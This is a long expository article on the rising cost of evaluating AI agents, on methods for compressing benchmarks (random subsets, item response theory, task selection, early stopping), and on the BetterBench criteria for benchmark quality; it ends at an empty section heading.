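Evaluation was already expensive before it involved agents. According to Hugging Face, running HELM, Stanford's collection of tests, in 2022 cost $85 to $10,926 per model in API fees, and about $100,000 for all 30 models including computing time. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) later spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent rollouts, or $1.84 each.

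| Evaluation | Date | Number of attempts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE-Bench, o1-preview | 2024 | 75 | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench, o1 | 2025 | 20 | about $9,500 |
| GAIA, one agent on HAL | 2025–26 | 165 | median $140, highest $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified, one model | June 2026 | 500 | $715 to $935 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, one model | June 2026 | 517 | $641 to $2,270 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, one system | July 2026 | 89 | $73 to $457 |
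| AutoformBench, nine models | November 2026 | 3,069 | $125,606 |

The GAIA figures come from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026), which notes that the highest one does not account for caching. The two SWE-bench rows come from *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which took them from the OpenHands Index, a public leaderboard that runs every model in the OpenHands scaffold. The Terminal-Bench row gives the costs per task that Joshi and colleagues collected, multiplied by the number of tasks.

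*AutoformBench* (2026) is both the most recent and the most expensive evaluation in the table. It tests whether agents can write advanced mathematics in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Running nine models on it cost an average of $41 per attempt, and three times as much in total as running HAL's nine models on nine benchmarks.

Failed attempts accounted for 61.8% of the spending on AutoformBench. They cost $57 on average, while successful ones cost $28, probably because an agent that has not found a solution keeps working until it gives up or reaches a limit. The 59 tasks that no model solved cost almost $30,000. A trial run on easy tasks will therefore underestimate the budget for a hard benchmark.

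### More money does not reliably buy a higher score

On HAL's version of Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40% for $1,577 with one scaffold, and GPT-5 scored 42% for $171 with another. With 300 tasks, chance could easily explain the two-point difference in score, but not the ninefold difference in cost. Kapoor and colleagues use this case to show the effect of the scaffold, but the model changed too, so the comparison can't separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

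Hugging Face reports an even wider cost spread from Exgentic, a project that spent $22,000 testing agent configurations and found that costs varied 33-fold on identical tasks. Hugging Face attributes the spread to the scaffold, but if the configurations also used different models, some of it comes from token prices.

Liu and Han ran the same models in different scaffolds and found that the scaffold's effect on cost varies greatly between models. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Claude Opus 5.5 cost between $0.39 and $0.42 per attempt in all three scaffolds. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 of 90 in OpenCode, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the extra cost comes from the instructions and tool descriptions sent with every step, which total 16,600 tokens in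 Claude Code and 7,000 in OpenCode.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that tokens per solved task differ 40-fold between scaffolds, while pass rates differ by at most 8 points. It infers that spending also differs roughly 40-fold, other things being equal. But the average price per token is seldom equal, because most of the extra tokens in a long session are likely to be cached and billed at a fraction of the full price.

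A more expensive scaffold can raise the average score without helping on most tasks. Joshi and colleagues compared direct answers from Fable 5 with answers from their own scaffold on 53 clinical questions. The scaffold raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $2.13 and the average score by 19.9 points, but on the median question the score fell by 1.5 points. Five questions accounted for nearly two-thirds of the average gain. Paying for more reasoning doesn't always help either. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning effort 36 times, and in 21 of those comparisons the higher setting was no more accurate.

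### Accuracy-cost frontiers

A ranking by score alone doesn't show these differences. Kapoor and colleagues plot each agent's accuracy against its cost and draw a line through the highest accuracy available at each cost, called the accuracy-cost frontier or Pareto frontier. An agent is on the frontier if no other agent, and no mixture of agents, achieves at least the same accuracy for less money. A mixture might send 30% of the tasks to one agent and 70% to another, so its accuracy and cost fall between theirs.

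*GAIA Benchmark*, a page of HAL's leaderboard, lists five agents on the frontier in a version whose newest models date from August 2025. The last column divides each agent's extra cost by the number of extra tasks it solved.

| Model | Tasks solved, of 165 | Total cost | Cost of each extra task |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 60 | $4.97 | – |
| o4-mini, high effort | 90 | $59.39 | $1.81 |
| o4-mini, low effort | 96 | $73.26 | $2.31 |
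| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, high effort | 106 | $122.49 | $4.92 |
| Claude Opus 4, high effort | 107 | $665.89 | $543.40 |

The final step costs $543 for a single task. Each agent ran only once, so Claude Opus 4 could easily lose its place on the frontier in a rerun. Another entry with Claude Opus 4 solved 95 tasks for $1,686, while o4-mini solved 96 for $73.

Across HAL's nine benchmarks, the most expensive model reached the accuracy-cost frontier only once, while the very cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash reached it on seven. This is partly because Kapoor and colleagues start the frontier at zero accuracy for zero dollars, so a cheap enough agent can qualify even if it fails most of the tasks. Someone who needs at least 60% of the tasks solved can ignore the part of the frontier below that accuracy.

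Frontiers also go out of date when prices change. The price of o3 fell by 80% after its release. Claude Opus 4.1 is on the frontier for one of eight benchmarks when models are compared by dollars and for three when they are compared by tokens. If evaluators publish counts of fresh, cached and output tokens, readers can redraw the frontier at current prices. The best choice also depends on the budget. *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research tasks, finds that the leading agent changes with the spending limit per run.

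### Testing the newest models and waiting for cheaper ones

Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, describes how testing the newest reasoning models is becoming more expensive while reaching any fixed level of performance is becoming cheaper. Testing is expensive because reasoning models do better when they can spend more on each task, and Cottier suggests that thorough and timely testing might cost millions of dollars a year. The price of a fixed level of performance, such as answering PhD-level science questions as well as GPT-4 does, falls by between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level.

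That range is too wide for planning a budget. After a year, matching the performance in the $10,400 test would cost about $1,150 if prices fell 9-fold and about $12 if they fell 900-fold. Cottier also doubted in 2025 whether such rapid falls would continue.

Coding agents have also become cheaper to run. HAL's run of Claude Opus 4.1 in SWE-agent solved 68% of 50 SWE-bench tasks at $27 per task. In Liu and Han's test from October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 solved at least 80% of 45 harder tasks at about $0.40 per task, which is more than 60 times cheaper. HAL didn't count the cache discount, but even if that explains a factor of five, the cost per task fell more than 12-fold in little over a year.

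If outsiders wait for prices to fall before testing a model, people will already be using it by the time they can afford the tests. Cottier worries that without expensive early tests, nobody will foresee the effects of abilities that soon become cheap and widespread. Falling prices also do little to help anyone reproduce a published score, because that requires the original model, and most of the savings come from switching to a newer one.

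### Who can afford independent testing

Hugging Face argues in an article that academic groups, government safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits when they test the newest agents. If that is right, the companies that build the models will also produce most of the evidence about them. The article supports its argument mainly with prices, which show what a test costs but not how many groups gave up on running one.

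Projects that cut back their own tests provide more direct evidence. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of their Online Mind2Web tests because they expected the run to cost about $20,000, and they ran most of their other configurations only once. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, also runs each model once. A run of its predecessor, OSWorld, could cost thousands of dollars per model. OpenAI released a cheaper version of PaperBench that grades the code without running it, because many groups could not afford the full version.

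Cost is not always a convincing reason to omit error bars. *Tracing the Cascade* (2026) leaves them out because of the "prohibitive computational cost" of testing 10 models on 1,295 questions. The whole evaluation cost about $350, so two more runs would have added about $700. A standard error across the questions would have cost nothing extra, since it requires only the existing scores.

Hugging Face's examples also come from the top of the cost range. The $2,829 GAIA run was the most expensive of 32, and the median was $140. Ndzomga's median costs for seven HAL benchmarks add up to $790 per agent. Hugging Face estimates that repeating everything on HAL eight times would cost $320,000, but few research questions require that, and two or three runs are often enough. The article mentions that the UK AI Security Institute has run agents for millions of steps, so at least one public body can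 pay for large tests.

Almost anyone can afford to evaluate cheaper models. In Liu and Han's experiments, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved about 83% of 445 SWE-bench tasks for about 64 yuan ($9) per pass. The evidence supports a narrower claim than Hugging Face's. A small group can test cheap models or run a leading model on a modest benchmark, but testing several leading models repeatedly on long tasks requires a large grant or free access.

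Kapoor and colleagues fund HAL with money from the foundations Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences and from three Princeton programmes, and with API credits from OpenAI and Google for testing their models. Credits make independent tests possible, but they also give the companies some influence over which models outsiders can afford to test. HAL left Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues do not list Anthropic among the companies they thank for credits, but the model's high price is enough to explain the omission.

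A team that can afford an evaluation may still be unable to run it all at once. Kapoor and colleagues found that Anthropic's default spending limit was $5,000 a month, even for customers in the highest tier. Without special approval, a team would have to spread the $10,400 test over three months, during which the provider could change the model or the system that serves it.

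## Cheaper evaluation and what it loses

A team that cannot afford to run a full benchmark can run part of it and estimate the rest, an approach called benchmark compression. Early work on question-answering benchmarks found large savings. According to Hugging Face, Yotam Perlitz and colleagues found in 2023 that HELM ranked models in nearly the same order with 100 to 200 times less computation. Their procedure, Flash-HELM, first tests every model with little computation, then uses more only on the leading candidates. *tinyBenchmarks* (Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) cut MMLU from about 14,000 questions to 100 and still estimated a model's full score to within about 2 percentage points on average.

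Both results come from sets of models that differ widely in ability. Small subsets do much worse at telling similar models apart.

### Random subsets

The simplest method is to pick k of the benchmark's N items at random and use the model's accuracy on them as the estimate. If the model would answer a share p of the full benchmark correctly, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/k · (N − k)/(N − 1) ).

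The second factor shrinks to zero as the subset approaches the whole benchmark, because fewer results remain unknown. For a model that scores 70% on MMLU, the standard error is 4.6 points with 100 questions and 1.4 points with 1,000.

These errors are not independent from one model to the next. If chance picks too many easy questions, nearly every model scores too high, because models tend to find the same questions easy. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, derive the typical size of this shared shift for M models:

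s = σ · √( (N − k) / (k(N − 1)) ) · √( ρ + (1 − ρ)/M ),

where σ is the standard deviation of a model's results across items and ρ is the average correlation between two models' results. With 100 MMLU questions, a σ of 0.46 and a ρ of 0.3, the shift is about 2.8 points for ten models. It never falls below 2.5, however many models the evaluators add. Most random subsets are therefore good, and a few are bad for the whole leaderboard at once. A shift that moves every model equally does at least leave their order unchanged.

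Ling, Zhong and colleagues propose BestRand, a method for screening out unrepresentative random subsets. It runs five earlier models on a random pool four times as large as the final subset. It then draws 128 candidate subsets from the pool and keeps the one on which the five models' scores are closest to their average scores on the whole pool. Across six subset sizes, this reduced the average error from 3.47 to 2.92 points on 44 text benchmarks and from 6.14 to 5.43 points on ten agent benchmarks.

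### Item response theory

More elaborate methods use earlier models' answers to learn about each item. Item response theory, which comes from the design of exams such as the SAT, gives each item a difficulty b and a discrimination a, and each model an ability θ. The probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b))).

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, determines how fast that chance changes with ability around that point. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance when a is 0.5 and a 95% chance when a is 3.

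Fitting these numbers requires a table of which earlier models answered which items correctly. Polo and colleagues took the results of 395 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, using three-quarters for fitting and the rest for testing. In its basic form, the fitting software adjusts every a, b and θ together to make the recorded answers as probable as possible, which means maximising

Σ [ y log P + (1 − y) log(1 − P) ],

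where y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the sum runs over all pairs of models and items. Polo and colleagues also build in assumptions about which values are plausible, which stops the estimates from running to extremes. Their version allows each model several abilities, since a model may be better at law than at mathematics.

Next, a clustering program sorts the items into 100 groups with similar fitted values and selects the item nearest the centre of each group. Each selected item, or anchor, has a weight equal to its group's share of the benchmark.

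A new model then answers only the anchors, and its weighted average on them is one estimate of the full score. To get a second estimate, the evaluators keep every a and b fixed, find the θ that best fits the model's answers, and use the formula to predict its results on all the other items.

An invented benchmark has 100 items and only three anchors, and every item in a group has the same a and b as its anchor.

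| Anchor | Items in group | a | b | New model's answer | P if θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | 1 | −1 | Right | 0.73 |
| Medium | 30 | 2 | 1 | Wrong | 0.12 |
| Hard | 20 | 1 | 3.5 | Wrong | 0.03 |

The weighted average is 50%, because it treats all 50 easy items as correct. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the sum of a(y − P) is zero. That happens at about θ = 0, where the three terms are 0.27, −0.24 and −0.03. A model of that ability should miss about a quarter of the easy items and get a few of the others right. Adding its one known correct answer to the predictions for the 97 unasked items gives

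1 + 49 × 0.73 + 29 × 0.12 + 19 × 0.03 ≈ 41,

or 41%. Polo and colleagues combine the two estimates, giving the weighted average a weight of

λ = B² / (V/n + B²),

where B is the typical error of the formula's predictions, n is the number of anchors and V/n is the variance of the weighted average. If B and V are both 0.05, λ is 0.13 with three anchors, so the final estimate is 42%. With 100 anchors λ would be 0.83, and the estimate would rest mostly on the model's actual answers.

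On MMLU, the error exceeded 4 points for only one of the 99 models tested, an extremely weak one. Random sampling would need about 330 questions to reach an average error of 2 points for a model that scores 70%, so clever selection reduces the number of questions about threefold. The rest of the 140-fold reduction is possible because MMLU has far more questions than an error of 2 points requires.

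### How far apart two models must be

An average error of 2 points matters more when two models are one point apart than when they are 20 points apart. In *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured the smallest gap on the full benchmark at which a subset ranks two models correctly at least 80% of the time. They used published results for 366 models on MMLU and 470 on three other benchmarks, and built each subset 50 times with different random splits of models and items.

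With ten MMLU questions, the gap had to be 20 points for a random subset and 12.5 for one chosen by the tinyBenchmarks method. With 500 questions, it had to be 2 points for both. On BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the gap for the tinyBenchmarks method had to be 16 points with ten items, 4 with 100 and 1 with 1,000. On the three larger benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with the other methods once the subset had about 250 items.

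The best method for very small subsets was the one from *Anchor Points* (2023), which groups items by how confident earlier models were in the correct answers. With ten BIG-bench Hard items, it needed a gap of only 6 points. With 1,000 items, it was the worst method, probably because its groups became uneven. On MMLU-Pro, nearly half of the groups then contained a single item, while the largest tenth of the groups held half the benchmark.

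Developers often need to compare models of the same size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 models with 8 billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were at most 5 points apart. No method could reliably order those pairs with 25 questions. Even with 1,000 questions, most methods needed a gap of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs were closer than that. A method counted as reliable here if it agreed with the full benchmark only 80% of the time, and guessing would agree half the time.

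### Discriminating items and configurations

Compression can also make a ranking more dependent on the configuration. In the fragility grid, which tested 12 models under 26 configurations, Parupudi estimated how well each item separates strong models from weak ones. Answers to the items that separated models better were somewhat more likely to switch between right and wrong when the configuration changed (correlation 0.28). On the 100 most discriminating items, an average of 96% of models switched, compared with 85% across all items.

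This is plausible because many models can only just answer, or only just miss, an item that separates models well, so a small change in the prompt may be enough to change the result. Selecting such items had a modest practical effect. The number of models that could rank first, depending on the configuration, rose from four on the full set to an average of 5.1 with 100 random items and 5.7 with the 100 most discriminating ones. About two-thirds of the increase to 5.7 therefore came from using fewer items, regardless of which were chosen. The 5.7 is an average over many versions of the subset because ties between items left 64 of the 100 places to chance.

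Parupudi presents this as a problem with benchmark compression in general, but did not test tinyBenchmarks itself. Polo and colleagues pick items that represent the whole benchmark, including its easy and hard parts, and weight them accordingly, rather than picking the 100 most discriminating items. They also had encouraging results when they used item response theory to predict how eight LLaMA models would do with different prompt templates. The safest reading is that a subset validated under one configuration needs another check before anyone uses it under a different one.

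### Choosing agent tasks of middling difficulty

Agent benchmarks leave less room for savings, although each task can cost several dollars. Many contain only 50 to 500 tasks, so keeping 10% of them could leave as few as five.

Ndzomga proposes running new agents only on tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. The reason comes from item response theory. If an agent has a chance p of solving a task, the result carries an amount of information about its ability proportional to

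p(1 − p).

For a task with pass rate p, the variance of the pass/fail score is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5, 0.21 at 0.3 or 0.7, and 0.09 at 0.1 or 0.9. A task that every agent fails can't help rank them.

On seven benchmarks, the rule removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making evaluations 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller (Hugging Face rounds this to 2 to 3.5). Assuming every task costs the same, the median saving per agent ranged from about $10 on τ-bench's airline tasks to $189 on Online Mind2Web. Hard tasks usually cost more, so removing them may save more than this.

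Ndzomga tested the rule on agents whose results were not used to choose the tasks. The rankings from the reduced set had an average Spearman correlation with the full rankings of 0.93 for agents with new scaffolds and 0.95 for agents that joined the leaderboard later. This measure is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. Some agreement is guaranteed, however, because the selected tasks make up 30% to 56% of the full benchmark. The correlations therefore measure how well the subset reproduces that leaderboard, not how well it would rank the agents on new tasks.

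Random subsets of the same size did almost as well on some benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, both methods averaged 0.98, but on Online Mind2Web, random subsets averaged 0.81 and the worst one scored 0.54, while the middling tasks averaged 0.92.

Actual scores were much harder to predict than rankings. Even with the best selection method for each benchmark, predictions explained 90% of the variation in full scores for familiar scaffolds but 65% for new ones. A new scaffold may help more on some tasks than on others, which changes how scores on the subset relate to full scores. Ndzomga therefore advises using a reduced set to publish either rankings alone or predicted full scores with their uncertainty.

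The rule also requires enough tasks of middling difficulty. SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, had only four out of 65, and they produced poor rankings. To measure difficulty, someone must first run at least five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and closer to fifteen for stable results.

### Stopping an attempt early

EarlyEval, by Shi and colleagues, keeps all the tasks but ends some attempts before the agent finishes. In one example from the coding scaffold OpenHands, the agent fixed a bug at step 23 and spent another 22 steps testing the fix. An observer who knew the correct solution could have recorded a success at step 23.

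EarlyEval learns to make such predictions from more than 21,000 old rollouts with known outcomes. It cuts each rollout into partial records, one ending at each step, and labels them all with the rollout's final result. Long rollouts produce more partial records, so each of their records counts for less. Two classifiers built from many small decision trees then learn to recognise success and failure. They use the agent's behaviour, such as how often it edits files or repeats an action, and the text of its actions and the replies it gets. Where a benchmark publishes correct solutions, they also use the overlap between the agent's work and those solutions.

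During a new attempt, each classifier estimates a probability after every step. The software stops the attempt and records the predicted result as soon as either probability crosses a preset threshold. To test this, Shi and colleagues left out each agent in turn and trained the classifiers on the others. The table gives results at the thresholds they recommend.

| Benchmark | Steps saved | Input tokens saved | Output tokens saved | Average error in an agent's score |
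|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 26% | 33% | 29% | 1.1 points |
| Toolathlon (tool use) | 23% | 44% | 29% | 0.9 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new model | 25% | 43% | 28% | 2.1 points |
| Terminal-Bench, new scaffold | 18% | 29% | 17% | 2.0 points |

On SWE-bench Verified, the software stopped 35% of attempts early and correctly predicted the outcome of 95% of those. A lower threshold saved 63% of the steps but raised the average error to 4.1 points. If costs are split between cached input, fresh input and output as in typical coding sessions, the recommended threshold would cut the bill by around 30%, which is less than task selection usually saves.

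The errors can also bias scores in one direction. The success classifier was unreliable outside SWE-bench Verified, so Shi and colleagues ranked agents on the other two benchmarks using only the failure classifier. Its mistakes can only lower a score, because they count a success as a failure. On Terminal-Bench with new models, agents lost 2.0 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenHands lost 4.6. On Toolathlon, the top three agents each lost more than the average. Strong agents may be more likely to recover from a bad start after which most agents in the training data would fail.

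Rankings from EarlyEval, which stops agent runs early, had Spearman correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 with rankings from full runs, although on Terminal-Bench with new models only 59% of agents kept their exact position. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for development but advise running agents to completion for published scores.

In principle, evaluators could both run fewer tasks and stop attempts early. Running 58% fewer tasks and spending 30% less on each would reduce the bill by a factor of about 3.4. The real saving would probably be smaller, because outcomes are hardest to predict for tasks of medium difficulty.

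### Benchmarks that train a model

Neither method helps much when each item requires training a model. The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, tests designs for neural networks that simulate physical systems such as fluids and supernovae. The protocol trains a new design for 12 hours on each dataset at each of five learning rates. This takes 80 training runs and 960 hours on an H100 graphics processor, or about $2,400 at Hugging Face's prices.

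With only 16 datasets, there are few near-duplicates to drop, and dropping the supernova data would leave the design untested on supernovae. Predicting the outcome from an agent's behaviour is not possible either, since there is no agent. The benchmark measures the quality of the trained network, and most of the cost comes before that quality can be measured.

Hugging Face includes MLE-bench and PaperBench among the benchmarks that are hard to compress. Their case is less clear-cut, because an evaluator could still run an agent on half of MLE-bench's 75 contests and save about half the processor time. The cheaper version of PaperBench changes the task instead. It halves the cost of the attempts to about $4,000 and cuts grading to $10 per paper, but it never runs the code, so it no longer tests whether the code reproduces the paper's results.

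### Uses that tolerate compression and uses that don't

Compression suits routine checks during development, when developers may test a model hundreds of times. The Pythia project, for example, published 2,464 saved versions of its 16 models from different points in training, and Perlitz and colleagues noted that evaluating such versions can cost more than training the models. Each check usually compares two versions on the same items, so a subset that is slightly too easy raises both scores. The changes that matter most are often large, and a later run on the full benchmark can correct a mistake.

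Close rankings need far more items. Let d be the true gap between two models and q the share of items that exactly one of them gets right. To put them in the right order 80% of the time, a random subset of a large benchmark needs about

k = 0.71 · q / d²

items. If q is 0.2, a gap of 5 points needs about 57 items, a gap of 2 points about 350, and a gap of 1 point about 1,400. Halving the gap quadruples the number of items, so for the closest pairs there is soon nothing left to save.

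Rare failures are easy to miss in a small sample. If a model leaks private data in 1% of tasks, a random set of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing no leak (0.99¹⁰⁰). Evaluators who see no failures in 100 tasks can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Selecting tasks by difficulty makes this worse because it drops the tasks that nearly all earlier agents passed, so evaluators miss any unexpected failures on them. Stopping an attempt early also hides what the agent would have done next.

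Whether a model crosses a safety threshold depends on its actual score, so a correct ranking is not enough. Suppose a developer must add safeguards if a model scores 20% or more on a test of dangerous abilities, and a compressed version of the test gives an estimate of 18%. If the average error is 2 points, there is roughly a one in five chance that the full score is above 20%. A method that can only underestimate scores, like the failure classifier in EarlyEval, is particularly unsuitable for this purpose.

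One compromise is to test in stages and stop once the answer is clear. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers on compression, describes several such methods. The stopping rule has to allow for repeated checking, since someone who checks after every item and stops at the first significant result will too often be misled by chance. Clear cases finish quickly, but comparing two closely matched models may take almost the full benchmark. The survey concludes that no compression ratio is safe for every benchmark, and that formal reports often still need complete runs for comparison with earlier results.

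### When new models differ from old ones

Every method fitted to earlier models assumes that the same items will be hard for new models. Polo and colleagues expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but answers complicated ones, and for models much stronger than those used for fitting. Training data can also cause errors, because each anchor in the small version of MMLU stands for about 140 questions on average, and a model that has memorised one anchor may get credit for all the questions it stands for.

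The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. When Polo and colleagues fitted their method on older models and tested it on the newest quarter of the leaderboard, the average error stayed at about 2 points. *Anchor Points* found that patterns from earlier models did not carry over to some new ones, and that fitting on models from several families worked best. In tests by Ling, Zhong and colleagues, every method that relied on fitted patterns did worse than random sampling when the new models were more recent, came from other families or had a different range of scores. For more recent models, the average error was 2.27 points with the tinyBenchmarks method and 2.01 with random subsets.

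That difference is small, and the comparison may be unfair to tinyBenchmarks. In their main experiments, Ling, Zhong and colleagues gave each method results from only five earlier models, while Polo and colleagues fitted theirs on about 300. The fitted methods improved when given results from more models. But few agent benchmarks have results from 300 agents, so the test with five is closer to what someone compressing a new agent benchmark would face.

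Random subsets have an advantage over fitted ones because their standard error does not depend on new models resembling old ones. Evaluators who use a fitted subset need to run a new model on the full benchmark occasionally and compare the results. Ndzomga suggests choosing new tasks when the Spearman correlation with the full ranking falls below 0.75. That threshold detects the problem late, because at 0.75 a subset typically puts more than one in five pairs of agents in the wrong order.

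## The BetterBench criteria for building and maintaining a benchmark

Reproducing a benchmark score depends on what the benchmark's developers published. If they left out the exact prompts or the scoring code, other teams have to write their own, and their scores can differ for that reason alone. In 2024, Reuel and colleagues drew up 46 criteria for a well-made benchmark and used them to grade 24 existing ones.

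### From interviews to criteria

The BetterBench team first read about benchmarks in AI and in other fields, including bioinformatics, environmental science and transistor hardware. Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024), a policy brief by the same researchers, groups the lessons under four aims. A benchmark should suit a practical use, measure what its developers intend, give scores that people can interpret, and be easy to obtain and run.

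The researchers then interviewed more than 20 policymakers, model developers, benchmark developers, model users and AI researchers, without a fixed list of questions. They used the interviews to divide a benchmark's life into five stages and identify what each group wanted at each stage.

Reuel and colleagues adopted a practice as a criterion only if benchmark developers could follow it themselves, they and their interviewees agreed that it was good practice, and an outsider could check it. They give advice but no grade when the right choice depends on the benchmark or outsiders can't easily verify it. They treat problems that benchmark developers can't solve alone, such as companies training models on test questions, as open challenges.

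Three of the researchers graded the same benchmark separately to find unclear wording, then revised the instructions. They also showed the criteria to members of all the groups they had interviewed and made changes in response.

### The five stages

At the design stage, developers decide what to measure and which tasks will measure it. Most of the 14 criteria for this stage concern explanation. Developers should define the ability they are testing, connect it to the tasks, describe how people should and should not interpret the scores, and report how well humans and random guessing do. A benchmark gets full marks on the criterion for prompt sensitivity only if it includes several versions of an input with the same meaning.

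The ten implementation criteria cover the data and the code. They include precautions against contamination, which happens when a model's training data contains the benchmark's items. Developers can encrypt the test files or add a canary string, a unique piece of text that helps companies find the benchmark in their training data and remove it.

Documentation has 19 criteria, including the origin of the data, the formula for the score, code comments, the licence, and acceptance by a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Maintenance has only three: a recent check that the code works, a feedback channel that someone answers, and a contact person.

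The policy brief lists 11 implementation criteria, which would make 47 in total. The extra criterion is probably reported uncertainty, which the team's checklist for developers puts under implementation and the full list puts under documentation. The checklist has 40 items. The six criteria it omits include a description of how the developers processed the raw data, which anyone rebuilding the benchmark would need.

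Developers retire a benchmark when models approach the maximum score, the task loses its relevance or a better test appears. Reuel and colleagues advise them to announce the retirement, archive the data and code, and suggest alternatives. They set no criteria for this stage because most of the benchmarks they examined were still in use, so their retirement could not yet be graded. But reviewers could check whether developers have announced in advance what would lead them to retire a benchmark. Without such a criterion, a benchmark can keep a good grade long after it has stopped distinguishing the best models.

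### Criteria that help others reproduce a score

The most directly useful criterion is whether a benchmark provides a script that replicates its published results. For full marks, the script must reproduce every result in the original paper, and the benchmark must also provide the inputs, settings such as random seeds, and the outputs, which other teams can then rescore.

Developers should also publish the evaluation code. Code can stop working when the software it depends on changes, so one criterion rewards a build status, an automatic check that shows whether the latest version runs. Another rewards a file listing every software library the benchmark needs, with version numbers, to guard against library changes like the one that altered the items in the HELM rerun.

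The data and prompts have to be accessible to evaluators but not necessarily public. Developers who worry about contamination can host them privately and still get full marks.

BetterBench has separate criteria for supporting hosted models and local models. For full marks on both, a benchmark's code must work with at least two APIs and run local models without much extra programming. Evaluators need API support to test most leading commercial models and local support to test models they have downloaded.

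The criterion on uncertainty is lenient. Developers get full marks if they run significance tests and report error bars for a single model, or state that the benchmark is perfectly deterministic. Error bars for one model can be a poor estimate of those for another. Developers may also wrongly assume that a temperature of zero makes their benchmark deterministic.

BetterBench has no criterion for version numbers. Reuel and colleagues advise developers to mark small corrections, such as the removal of a faulty prompt, and to release larger changes as a new version, as the developers of AgentBench did with versions 0.1 and 0.2. But they don't grade benchmarks on this advice, or on other choices that depend on context or are hard to verify. It is hard to see why, since a reviewer could check for version numbers in a few minutes. The omission matters more because the maintenance criteria reward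 recent changes to the code. Developers who edit a benchmark every month without numbering the versions can get full marks for maintenance, even if their changes make old and new scores impossible to compare.

Listing the corresponding author of the original paper is enough to meet the contact person criterion. The feedback criterion is stricter and requires developers to deal with every problem reported on GitHub within three months. A benchmark with no open reports also gets full marks, though Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that a lack of open reports could simply mean nobody uses the benchmark.

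### How the grading works

Reviewers give 15 points if a benchmark fully meets a criterion, 10 if it partly does, 5 if the developers mention the issue without acting on it, and 0 if they do neither. Reviewers skip criteria that don't apply. A benchmark's score for each stage is the average of its points for that stage, and the team regards 10 or more as reasonably good.

The table grades an invented benchmark of 500 legal questions on the ten implementation criteria.

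| Criterion | What the developers did | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation code | Published it for every metric | 15 |
| Replication script | Covered two of the paper's five results | 10 |
| Data and prompts | Published them all | 15 |
| Hosted models | Supported one API | 10 |
| Local models | Left users to write their own code | 0 |
| Canary string or encryption | Mentioned contamination but did nothing | 5 |
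| Test for training on the benchmark | Nothing | 0 |
| Warning about harmful content | Covered the questions but not the replies | 10 |
| Rules for using the benchmark | Nothing | 0 |
| Build status | Nothing | 0 |

The points add up to 65, so the implementation score is 6.5.

Reuel and colleagues report the design score separately and combine the other three stages into a usability score:

usability = (n_I·s_I + n_D·s_D + n_M·s_M) / (n_I + n_D + n_M),

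where s is the score for implementation, documentation or maintenance and n is the number of criteria that apply. If the legal benchmark scored 10 for documentation and 5 for maintenance, its usability score would be (65 + 190 + 15)/32, or 8.4.

### Results for 24 benchmarks

Sixteen of the benchmarks test foundation models, which are large general-purpose models such as language models. The other eight test other kinds of programs, such as those that learn to play video games or classify medical images. At least two of the researchers graded each benchmark independently, using only material from its developers, and then agreed on a final score.

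| Stage, from weakest to strongest | All 24 | Foundation models | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation | 6.2 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| Maintenance | 9.6 | 9.1 | 10.6 |
| Documentation | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Design | 10.8 | 10.6 | 11.2 |

Implementation is the weakest stage in both groups. Three benchmarks had an easy-to-run script for replicating all their published results, four had one that covered only some of the results, and seventeen had none. The average score on this criterion was 3.75.

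Fourteen benchmarks reported neither repeated runs nor any measure of uncertainty, so their users can't tell from the published results whether a gap between two models is due to chance. Only three had a build status.

The BetterBench paper found no statistically significant difference between the two groups in average design or usability scores, though with 16 benchmarks in one group and eight in the other, it could have detected only a large difference. The website describes the quality differences as statistically significant both within and across the groups, but the paper does not support the claim about differences across groups.

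MMLU scored lowest, with a weighted average of 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Reuel and colleagues use "weighted average" for the usability score, so these figures probably leave out the design criteria. They criticise the developers of GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini for reporting both benchmarks without mentioning the difference in quality, and the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect for including both. The criticism is stronger against the model developers, because a framework such as Inspect can make up for part of what MMLU lacks by supplying its own code and error bars, although that code may give different scores from the original.

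### Equal weights, coarse grades and gaming

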